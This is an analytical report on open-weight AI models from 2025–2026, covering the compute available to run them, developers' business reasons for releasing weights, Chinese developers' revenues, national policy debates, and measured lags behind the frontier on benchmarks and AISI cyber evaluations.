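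Even so, a developer with enough chips to train a competitive model can run many copies. Training V3 in two months would have taken about 1,900 chips, based on the chip-hours DeepSeek reported. By the 3*D*/*T* rule, with V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens as *D*, those chips could run up to 170,000 copies at 50 tokens a second. This is more than in the example because V3 has only 37 billion active parameters and training uses chips more fully than serving customers does.

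Publishing the weights removes the limit set by the developer's own chips, but the hardware for the largest models is expensive. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each, nearly filling the memory of eight Nvidia B200 chips. At Dean's estimate of $50,000 per chip, the hardware for the first copy would cost $400,000. Further copies on the same chips cost much less, until their conversations fill the remaining memory.

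### Who has the chips

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimated that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. These were OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta. OpenAI alone used about 10% to 15%.

Epoch AI's more detailed estimates from September total the equivalent of 6.1 million H100s for the five developers. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million by the end of 2025, but data centres had not yet installed all of them. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and the five developers used 38% of them. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running and they used 51%. The claim that they used less than half therefore depends on how quickly data centres install new chips.

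The five also use much of their compute for research and training. This work accounted for most of Anthropic's spending on compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

Some of the remaining compute went to smaller developers, companies that host open-weight models, and systems for recommending content, generating video and controlling robots. Epoch AI does not estimate how much each used. A million H100s, about a tenth of the remainder, could run up to 40 million copies of an open-weight model like the one in the example, or perhaps 10 million after dividing by four. A follower's lineage could therefore include a very large number of copies even if the follower had few chips.

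This may become harder as OpenAI and Anthropic take a larger share of the world's compute. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two companies start with 20% and increase their use a third faster than the total grows. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

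Chips are also getting harder for everyone else to obtain. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. By May, the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year. Companies that run open-weight models on rented chips pay these prices too.

Compute can also move quickly from one family of models to another. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre, which has computing power equivalent to about 300,000 H100s. xAI still has its Grok models, but those chips can now run Claude instead.

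### Frontier capability on a gaming card

People can also run capable models on their own computers. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that one gaming graphics card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. EXAONE 4.0 32B, which the South Korean company LG released in July 2025, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had scored seven months before. A small Qwen model released two weeks after EXAONE scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where o1 scored 52. As with QwQ-32B, the lag behind the frontier may be longer in ordinary use.

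More than a year later, this is still Epoch AI's latest measurement for consumer hardware. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its research, has entries up to 29 October 2026 but nothing newer on the subject. It includes a May 2026 estimate that the best open-weight models of any size were four months behind the frontier on average. Models small enough to run on a gaming card were probably further behind.

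The investor Tunguz claims that Google's free Gemma 4 E4B matches GPT-4o and runs entirely on a phone, 23 months after GPT-4o came out. His comparison uses HumanEval, a programming test, so it is weak evidence that the two models are equally useful for other work.

A gaming card or phone has too little memory to serve many people at once, so most of these devices will run only one or a few copies of a model. But their owners don't have to rent chips in a data centre.

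## Why followers release open-weight models

People can run capable models on their own hardware only because some developers publish the weights. Publishing them also lets other companies sell the developer's product. On 26 August 2026, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash and put the model on the OpenRouter marketplace at half price. Other companies began selling access within hours. There were 12 after a day and 26 by 15 September, eight of which charged less than Z.ai. In 20 days, Z.ai's share of the model's tokens on OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22%. Total use of the model rose 17%, but Z.ai's daily volume fell 70%.

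These figures come from *How do Chinese AI companies make money?*, an October 2026 report for Epoch AI by Cheryl Wu and Anson Ho, as reported in 张's Chinese news article *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*. Whether a developer can afford such losses depends mostly on what else it sells.

### Companies that sell something else

Anyone who runs a free model needs chips, and most buyers still get them from Nvidia. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* interprets Nvidia's growing family of open Nemotron models as a bet that customisable AI will increase demand for its chips and software.

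Amazon rents out computing and sells access to many companies' models through a service called Bedrock. When OpenAI published two open-weight models in August 2025, Atul Deo, a product director at Amazon's cloud division, said Amazon had invested in making its cloud "the best place to run them" (Amazon's *OpenAI open weight models available today on AWS*). On 1 December 2026, Amazon released its own open-weight model, the 1.1-trillion-parameter Ergo. Amazon says its Trainium3 chips run Ergo at more than 400 tokens a second, and that a version in limited preview reaches 2,200 by also using another specialised chip (Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*). Anyone can download Ergo, but customers who want that speed will have to buy it from Amazon.

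Alibaba also has a cloud business. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, says the open-model ecosystem has increased demand for cloud computing in a virtuous circle. By 张's figures, Alibaba's revenue from AI cloud and computing services reached $7.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up 45% in a year. That is about twelve times the rate at which Alibaba earns money from selling access to models. Much of this cloud revenue would exist without Qwen, but the comparison shows that Alibaba risks little by giving some models away. In *Open models recap*, Lambert says he thinks the small Qwen models are succeeding wildly at attracting developers who may later become cloud customers.

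### Companies that mainly sell models

Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and MiniMax have no comparable business to fall back on. Open weights help them reach customers who would not send private documents to a little-known foreign company, because those customers can run the model themselves or use a host they already trust. Fortune (2026) lists lower cost, easier customisation and assurance about data among the reasons American businesses choose open-weight models. Ramp, a company that tracks business spending, found that 6.1% of its AI-buying customers paid for platforms offering such models in July 2026, up from 4.5% in January.

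The shift is much larger on OpenRouter, where Chinese models received nearly half of all requests in October, but customers there may not care much about brands. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 Flash became popular there under the name Ox Alpha before Z.ai confirmed it was the developer.

A developer that is short of chips loses fewer sales by releasing its weights. In July, Lambert described Moonshot's service for Kimi K3 as "totally broken" because demand exceeded supply. Moonshot loses no revenue when a customer it cannot serve goes to another host, although that host may also win customers Moonshot could have served. Wu and Ho estimate that DeepSeek uses more than 70% of its compute for training, which leaves little for customers. But a shortage cannot be the original reason DeepSeek releases weights, because it was doing so before its models were widely known.

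DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has given recruitment as a reason for releasing open-weight models. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, he called open source more of a cultural act than a commercial one. He said technical people find it rewarding when others follow their work, and that this attracts them to a company. DeepSeek's unusually detailed papers fit this explanation, because they do more for its researchers' reputations than releasing the weights alone would.

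Outsiders may also improve the model. Lambert's co-host, Florian Brand, says developers now give weights to partners before release so that the software for running the model is ready on the first day. Hosting companies then compete to make it faster. Other companies adapt it for particular tasks, as many have done with Qwen and GLM. The developer benefits directly from these adaptations only if the companies publish what they did, and few have the hardware to work on the largest models.

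Free models can also force a leader to lower its prices. One investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95% of businesses' requests. American companies did cut or freeze prices in the summer of 2026, which shows that open models had an effect but not that followers intended it. Open models put the same pressure on other followers, whose products are closer substitutes for them. After Moonshot launched Kimi K3, shares in one listed Chinese AI company fell 40% in two days, according to Fortune (2026).

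### What Chinese developers earn

Wu and Ho examined five sources of revenue: consumer apps, access to models, custom work for businesses and governments, licence fees, and indirect gains in cloud computing and advertising. The table combines their revenue estimates with gross margins (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service) from the research firm Rhodium Group, as reported in 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026).

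| Developer | Annualised revenue, September 2026 | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion | 65% |
| OpenAI | $40 billion | No estimate |
| ByteDance | $4 billion | No estimate |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion | No estimate |
| Z.ai | $1.8 billion | 26% (first half of 2026) |
| Moonshot | About $1 billion | No estimate |
| DeepSeek | About $1 billion | 45% (July 2026) |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion | 18% (first half of 2026) |

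The six Chinese companies together earn about a tenth as much as the two American ones. Openness explains only part of the gap. ByteDance has kept most of its Doubao models closed and still earns a small fraction of what OpenAI does. Chinese consumers also pay little for AI. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax's apps had about 27.6 million monthly users, of whom 6% paid. The apps' gross margin was under 5%, compared with 69% for MiniMax's model access and business services.

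Open weights do the most damage to the business of selling model access. Z.ai's gross margin on that business was 19% in 2025 and 25% in the first half of 2026. DeepSeek is an exception, with an estimated margin of 70% to 80% on its V4 models, because it runs them very efficiently. But DonanımHaber's *Çinli yapay zekâlar kullanımda zirvedeler ama gelir üretmekte zorlanıyorlar*, which also relays Epoch AI's data, says an outside host was selling V4 Pro in mid-September for 87% less than DeepSeek's price.

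Wu and Ho estimate that only about 8% of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models goes to DeepSeek. This estimate probably covers only part of the market. If all of DeepSeek's $1 billion in annual revenue were 8% of customer spending, customers would be spending more than $12 billion a year on its models, which is more than all six Chinese companies earn combined.

Custom installations used to be a safer source of income. Z.ai got 74% of its 2025 revenue from private deployments for customers such as government bodies, state-owned companies and banks, at a gross margin of about 49%. But each installation needed its own delivery and maintenance, so costs grew with sales. Z.ai deliberately moved away from this work, which fell to 13.5% of revenue in the first half of 2026.

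Moonshot is trying to charge the hosts instead. Its licence for Kimi K3 requires companies that sell access to models and have annual revenue above $20 million to sign a commercial agreement. Moonshot has sought up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from K3 on their clouds. Z.ai has a revenue-sharing deal with Amazon, which added GLM-5.3 to Bedrock in October. Such deals could make open releases much easier to sustain, but the legal basis for the licences is uncertain. American copyright normally requires a human author, but an automated process produces a model's weights. Moonshot would also struggle to find out who uses K3 and how much they earn from it.

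For now, investors pay for more of the training than customers do. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, up from 9 billion yuan in all of 2025. Their combined annual revenue is under $5 billion. 凤凰网, citing Rhodium's figures, reports that Moonshot's valuation rose from about $4 billion at the end of 2025 to $50 billion in August. Releasing a model for free may be worth the lost sales if its wide use persuades investors to fund the next one, though investors might have valued Kimi K3 just as highly if Moonshot had kept it closed.

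### National policies

China's government encourages open releases. In a speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026, President Xi Jinping committed to openness and open source as a strategy, though Lambert notes that he gave few details. Lambert also reports that the Qwen team announced an open-weight release of its next large model at about the same time, which he considered a big change. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a study by Stanford researchers, concludes that government support has played a substantial part in the development of Chinese open-weight models but does not alone explain their success. It also warns that the support may not last.

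The state also funds part of the industry. Rhodium estimates that state funds and related institutions provided about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI in 2026. In chips and servers, state-backed investors provided 47% and banks, most of them state-owned, another 14%. This money supports closed developers as well as open ones, so it is weaker evidence of a policy on openness than Xi's speech is.

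Chinese companies describe open models as a service to poorer countries. Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, told students in Hong Kong that open-source AI would lower costs and suit countries short of money and talent, according to the South China Morning Post. Releasing open models also serves Chinese interests if developers in those countries come to depend on them. An editorial in The Indian Express argues that the country whose models developers prefer could shape technical standards and the businesses that grow around them.

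American companies made a similar argument while officials in Washington were considering a ban on Chinese models. On 24 July 2026, a group led by Microsoft published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The signers argued that open weights let organisations use advanced AI without paying frontier prices, spread the gains beyond a few companies, and protect customers from depending on one supplier. They acknowledged that a developer cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparable models, and that relying on a few closed models creates a few points of failure.

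They asked policymakers for four main things:

- more access to computing for start-ups and researchers;
- public investment in shared datasets, tools and tests;
- no premature restrictions on open models;
- laws aimed at unlawful extraction from closed models, without broad limits on distillation.

In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signers and read the letter as an attempt to prevent government limits. Many of the signers sell chips, computing or access to other companies' models, so they would gain from more open releases, whoever made them. Google and OpenAI signed, but Anthropic did not. The letter does not mention China, and several signers, including France's Mistral, are not American.

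Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter in his first post on X. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that "having more models is a good thing" but avoided opposing the ban outright, according to Fortune (2026). In August, Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argued that rules penalising open models at home would leave other countries to lead in them. By September, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it, according to Mozilla.

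Some governments and communities want models that neither an American nor a Chinese company controls. In Switzerland, a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. A Māori broadcaster in New Zealand has built speech models under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, says none of these groups could have rented what they built. A country would also gain some independence by running Kimi K3 on its own servers, but only until it wanted a better model.

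### Meta's changes of course

Meta has changed its mind about open models often enough to test these explanations. In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg argued in his essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* that open models would keep power from concentrating in a few companies and let outsiders check the models for problems. He also complained about the fees and rules Apple imposes on developers, and did not want Meta to depend on another company's AI in the same way. Giving away its Llama models cost Meta little because, as he wrote, the company did not make its money by selling access to them. NZ Herald's *Meta releases open source AI model* pointed out that Meta had no large cloud business through which to sell AI, and compared its plan to the way Google gains influence from Android.

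A year later, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks of superintelligence (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model. By then, Meta was trying to compete directly with OpenAI and Anthropic, and Llama had fallen behind the rest of the industry (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition*).

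Meta began releasing weights again in August with a smaller model, Muse Glimmer. On 12 October it announced its stronger Muse Wonder models, which it kept closed, and three days later it published the weights of Muse Spark Open. Meta based this model on Muse Spark 1.2 and gave it extra safety training, according to Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026). Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* reports that Meta said the model met release criteria derived from its safety framework.

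Meta's commercial position best fits the timing of these changes. Meta gave away Llama when it had no model business to protect, kept Muse Spark closed while it was Meta's best model, and released a version of it three days after announcing something better. Safety also explains some of the changes, since Meta became more cautious as its models became more capable and did additional work before releasing Muse Spark Open. Zuckerberg's stated principle cannot explain them, because he was still arguing against the concentration of AI when Meta released that model, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*.

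Chinese competition and the July letter may have affected the timing of Meta's open release, but Meta had already planned it. In April, three months before Kimi K3, Epoch AI noted that Meta intended to "eventually" offer open versions of its new models. The release has not given Meta a clear lead among open-weight models. On Meta's own tests, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on a programming benchmark, compared with 85 for Kimi K3, although it did better on a test of choosing and using tools.

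### Reasons to stop

Alibaba has also moved towards selling its best model and giving away others. AI Proem's *Inside China's AI Monetization Engine* describes a hybrid strategy with a growing share of closed flagships. Alibaba has kept Qwen4-Max closed even after the July promise of an open large model, which had looked like a return to openness. Government encouragement may have influenced one release without changing the company's general policy.

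A developer can also keep publishing weights but on stricter terms. Brand says that MiniMax's licences have become increasingly restrictive. In July he wondered whether Xi's speech would reverse this, since MiniMax is listed and its investors expect revenue. Baidu moved in the other direction, giving up its commitment to closed models in 2025 and citing DeepSeek's success as a reason.

Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because the model's cybersecurity skills could be misused, though it eventually published them. As models become more dangerous, such delays may get longer, or governments may forbid some releases. The Chinese government could also decide that a capability is too valuable to share with other countries and tell developers not to release it. A developer that depends on state investment would find it hard to refuse.

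### Effects on the number of lineages

An open-weight release can remove a company's reason to start its own model lineage, and adapting the released model does not create one. A company that wants a model for legal documents or customer service can fine-tune GLM or Kimi K3 for far less than pre-training would cost. Lambert says companies are making rapid progress at this and expects a fine-tuned K3 to match the leading models in many narrow fields. Those companies may do well without ever learning to train a frontier model.

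Open releases make it cheaper to start a new line of models, and Thinking Machines drew on two such releases for Inkling. Fully open projects such as the Swiss project are particularly useful for this, even if their models are weak, because they publish the data and code that most companies keep private.

After training its first model, a new developer has difficulty earning enough to train a second and third. Z.ai spent an estimated $216 million on R&D compute in the year to June 2025. At its 25% gross margin on model access, it would need about $860 million in sales to cover that spending. At Anthropic's 65% margin, it would need about $330 million. Free models are only one cause of the difference in margins, but they make it hard for any follower to charge more than the cost of running a similar model. Z.ai's sales have grown enough to cover that level of spending, but most new developers'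 sales have not.

Companies with other income can more easily keep developing a model lineage under these conditions. Amazon plans to train larger successors to Ergo and can pay for them with income from its cloud business. Nvidia can pay for Nemotron from chip sales, and it is buying Reflection, an independent developer of open models. Open releases may therefore keep the number of lineages fairly stable, but with more of them owned by large companies or dependent on governments and investors willing to wait for returns.

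If Moonshot and DeepSeek stopped publishing weights, they would continue developing their own models and might earn more from them. Developers that have not yet started would be worse off, because they would have to work from older models and papers.

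## How far followers trail the frontier

Anyone can test an open-weight model, so most published estimates of the lag compare the best open-weight model with the best closed one. This only roughly compares followers with leaders, because it leaves out xAI, a follower whose main models are closed, and Alibaba's best models, which the company now keeps closed. Other studies compare countries or measure one skill. For example, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two Chinese models 4 to 7 months behind closed ones.

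| Source | Comparison | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight and closed | ECI | 3 months on average (7 points) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed, since January 2026 | ECI | 4 months on average (8 points) |
| Epoch AI, from 2023 to about the end of 2025 | Chinese and American | ECI | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
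| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight and closed | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 with closed models | A cyber version of the ECI | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro with closed models | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo with closed models | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 177 days |

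The average lag for Chinese models is high partly because it goes back to 2023. At the end of that year, the best Chinese model in Epoch AI's September 2026 table was 9 points below GPT-4. In the summer of 2024, the best open-weight model was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which shortened the open-weight lag but not the Chinese one.

### Choosing the model to match

Llama 3.1 405B came out on 23 July 2024. Raschka puts its lag at 71 days, counting from the release of GPT-4o. It was also the first open-weight model to score higher than GPT-4 on the ECI, 16 months after GPT-4's release. The lag is much shorter than the time taken to catch up with GPT-4 because the frontier rose by less than 3 ECI points in the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Epoch AI finds that GPT-4 led the index for about a year, while no later model has led for much more than three months.

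Tiny differences in score can also change the measured lag. Llama 3.1 405B scores 0.2 points above GPT-4o on the ECI, so the first closed model to match it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released only 33 days before Llama.

Z.ai's GLM-5.1 is a more extreme case. In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, it scored 149.9, just under the 150.0 of GPT-5, which came out eight months before it. By September, Epoch AI had refitted the index, and GLM-5.1 scored 150.9. The first model to reach that score on the refitted index was Gemini 3 Pro, so GLM-5.1's measured lag at release fell from eight months to under five, although the model had not changed.

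The scores are uncertain. Kimi K3's score is 157.3, with a 90% confidence interval from 154.7 to 159.7. Even if the leaders' scores were exactly right, a score at the top of that range would have put Kimi K3 less than 3 months behind the frontier on the day Moonshot announced it, and a score at the bottom would have put it about 7 months behind.

Epoch AI's average lag of four months is also hard to reconcile with its average gap of 8 points. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, a gap of 8 points should be a lag of nearly seven months. Part of the difference may arise because the frontier moves in jumps. But applying Raschka's rule to the three open-weight models that set ECI records between January and May 2026 gives lags at release of 140 to 173 days, or about five months on average. Epoch AI's method therefore seems to give shorter lags than Raschka's.

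### Kimi K3 on different tests

Estimates of how far a single model trails the frontier can differ more than estimates for different models. In July 2026, scaling01 put Kimi K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the American frontier on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. Raschka gets 95 days using the Progress Index, counting to the day Moonshot published the weights.

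Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index, by scaling01's count, and Kimi K3 is good at both. People chose the index's weights, whereas the ECI fits its scores to the data. scaling01 therefore treats the index as a measure of everyday usefulness and the ECI as a measure of general capability.

Kimi K3's lag also depends on the skill. It matched Claude Fable 5 at writing fast code for AI chips and ranked first on a leaderboard for web pages. In early results on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, it still trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. A single lag estimate for "Chinese AI" or "open models" averages over differences this large.

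Developers can choose tests that suit their models. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 tests, and the model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Twenty-four of the tests involved images or agent work. None covered cybersecurity, biology or very long documents, and scaling01 found no serious mathematics benchmarks among them.

Percentages can make a gap look smaller than it is. Stanford's AI Index concluded in 2026 that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026). The index put the lead of Anthropic's best model at 2.7% in March and said the two countries had traded first place several times since early 2025. But Epoch AI found that every frontier model on the ECI since 2023 was American.

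Different tests can produce different leaders, but the percentage gap between scores is misleading whichever test is used, because its size depends on where the index puts zero. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, the best Chinese model in Epoch AI's table scored only 6.5% lower, but the frontier had passed that model's level seven months earlier.

None of these lags accounts for cost either. A 100-million-token run of one of AISI's simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, which might make up for some of V4-Pro's weakness. Followers closer to the frontier cost more. Artificial Analysis found that Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per task, nearly as much as GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.04, while V4-Pro cost $0.04.

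### Do public benchmarks flatter followers?

Developers can train towards public benchmarks, but this is much harder with private ones because the organisers keep the questions secret. If followers depend more on such training than leaders do, they should be further behind on private benchmarks than on public ones.

A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks, eight of them private, found that open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind closed models on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. It set a series of score thresholds on each benchmark and measured how long after the first closed model the first open-weight model crossed each one. The estimates are based on about 110 crossings.

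Secrecy may not explain the whole difference. People who run private benchmarks often send their questions to outside hosts that promise not to keep them, rather than to the Chinese developers' own services. A model that a host has set up badly can score lower without anyone noticing. Closed models don't have this problem, because their developers serve them. AISI also used outside hosts for the open-weight models it tested.

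All three benchmarks that the comparison classed as reasoning tests were private, so it can't separate the effect of private questions from that of weaker reasoning. Some of the private questions may also have reached leading developers. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath, and ARC-AGI's testers have to send their questions to closed models through the developers' servers. Either route could raise the leaders' scores and make the gap look larger.

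In October 2026, Artificial Analysis changed its index to use mostly private tests, and the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model rose from 3 points to 12. This is consistent with the idea that public tests make followers look closer to the frontier than they are. But the new version also contains different tasks, and a point on it may not represent the same amount of capability as a point on the old one, so the lag did not necessarily quadruple.

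AISI's results are useful because the institute gave every model the same 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The tasks cover skills such as finding vulnerabilities and breaking encryption. GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months before it, at every level of difficulty.

In a longer test, models had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. AISI estimates the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average it got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and had not been at the frontier for cyber skills.

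AISI considers the longer tests weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and it can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked cyber skill or because it lost track of a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have underestimated them slightly. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, likewise judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cyber work than the strongest closed American models.

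The evidence suggests that public benchmarks understate how far followers trail the frontier, though probably by less than the twofold difference in the 17-benchmark comparison. A lag of four or five months on a public index probably corresponds to about six or seven months on long or unfamiliar tasks. The lag could be longer in ordinary work, where nobody has measured it well.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

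Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that followers are catching up faster. They divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. In each era, they say, a leader jumps ahead with a new kind of model and the others then work out how to reproduce it. They used a different set of benchmarks for each era to measure how long open-weight models took to match that era's first closed model. They report that this time has halved with each era.

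The measured time to catch up depends on the tests used. Cloutier and colleagues say the reasoning gap took 8.5 months to close, from o1-preview in September 2024 to the updated R1 in May 2025. Raschka starts at the same point but counts the original R1 as a match, which gives 130 days. On the SemiAnalysis tests, the original R1 was still 12 points short of a match.

The agent era is even harder to date. An open-weight model passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, close to half of 8.5. But GPT-5.2 was the stronger closed model on the same tests at the start of that era, and an open-weight model took 6 months to pass it. Cloutier and colleagues start the era with Opus 4.5 because experts found it more reliable in use. With only three eras to compare, whether the time appears to have halved depends largely on that choice.

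In the 17-benchmark comparison, by contrast, the gap was smallest around R1's release in January 2025 and has grown since. Epoch AI's average also rose slightly, from three months to four, but AISI found a narrower gap in 2026 than in 2025.

Measuring the lag by one rule on one index makes these results easier to reconcile. The table below lists open-weight models that set a new record among open-weight models in Epoch AI's September data, and shows how long before each one's release the first frontier model with at least the same score came out.

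| Open-weight model | Release date in the data | First frontier model to match it | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | o1-mini | 105 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | o1 | 34 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | May 2025 | o1 | 162 days |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | o3 | 204 days |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | o3 | 229 days |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | GPT-5 | 173 days |
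| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153 days |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 210 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 133 days |

On this measure the lag was shortest with R1, grew during 2025 and has since fallen somewhat. The apparent trend therefore depends on when a study starts, because followers have lost ground since January 2025 but gained some since late 2025. The lags for the 2026 records average about five months, with no clear trend.

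The timing of AISI's comparison also favoured followers, because it matched GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro to closed models from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that the institute has seen. AISI warns that the lag it measured does not predict how soon open-weight models will make similar jumps.

### Models that leaders have not released

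Leading developers usually finish training a model well before they release it, and lags measured between public releases leave out this period. Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They also estimate that 114 days passed between the end of Mythos's training and Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5, assuming that training ended in mid-February 2026.

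Amazon's Ergo came out 175 days after Fable 5, the first public model as capable as Ergo. But Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview from 24 February, and scaling01 estimates that it was about as capable as Fable 5. Counted from that date, Ergo was 280 days behind, or about nine months. The comparison is rough because the version employees had in February may not have been the one Anthropic later described.

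But followers also have unreleased models. Amazon's staff must have had Ergo for some time before December, so the true lag between the two companies is longer than the public lag only by the difference between their release delays. scaling01 thinks American companies' more thorough safety testing adds about a month. The difference would be larger when a leader deliberately withholds a model, as scaling01 suspected OpenAI and Anthropic were doing in July because the legal position on releasing their most capable models was unclear.

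Cloutier and colleagues reply that long delays are nothing new and so can't explain why followers now seem to catch up faster. That is a fair answer about the trend, but the delay still adds to the present lag, so a government worried about what a leader can already do internally should add it to any figure in the tables above.

### How many developers are near the frontier

Epoch AI's September table also lets readers count developers, open or closed, judging each by its best model. The counts include the leader.

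| Date | Within 6 months | Within 12 months | Within 8 ECI points | Held first place during the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | 6 | 9 | 2 | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| 31 December 2025 | 3 | 8 | 3 | OpenAI, Google |
| 1 September 2026 | 5 | 10 | 8 | OpenAI, Anthropic |

The number of developers within a year of the frontier has hardly changed, though some have dropped out and others have joined. Six were within a year on all three dates: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Microsoft and Mistral dropped out after 2024, and Mistral was about 20 months behind by September 2026. Moonshot and Z.ai joined in 2025, and Thinking Machines in 2026. Meta fell to nearly 16 months behind at the end of 2025 but was back within 7 months by September 2026. The latest count includes ten developers, six American and four Chinese.

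The number of developers within six months of the frontier is much less stable. In September 2026, Moonshot, Google and Alibaba only just qualified at 180 days behind each, while xAI, DeepSeek and Meta missed the cutoff at 208 days. A cutoff of five and a half months would have included only OpenAI and Anthropic, and one of seven months would have included eight developers.

A single release can have the same effect on the count in points. When OpenAI released the full o1 in December 2024, the number of developers within 8 points of the frontier fell from eight the day before to two the day after. The count of eight in September 2026 may have been just as brief, since Claude Fable 5.1 came out on the day Epoch AI collected its data and isn't in the table. If the next frontier model had scored about 165 points, in line with Epoch AI's trend, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot would have stayed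 within 8 points of the frontier without releasing anything new.

The best evidence for late 2026 is Raschka's comparison, which uses a different index and covers only the leading open-weight models. On 3 December, Moonshot was 93 days behind Anthropic's frontier and Amazon was 177 days behind, both less than six months. Amazon's last model in the ECI table, from December 2024, was about 21 months behind at the end of that year.

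The twelve-month counts are probably too low because the table has no models from ByteDance, for example, and none from Amazon after 2024. But a developer stays in the count for months after its last release, even if it has stopped trying to compete.

Between the start of 2024 and September 2026, OpenAI held first place for 75% of the time, Anthropic for 21% and Google for 4%. The margins were often too small to be sure who was ahead. Claude Fable 5, for example, led GPT-5.5 Pro by less than a point, and their confidence intervals overlap almost completely. Other developers have sometimes come close, and xAI's Grok 4 was less than a point behind the leader in July 2025. On 1 September 2026, though, no developer outside these three was within 5 points of first place.

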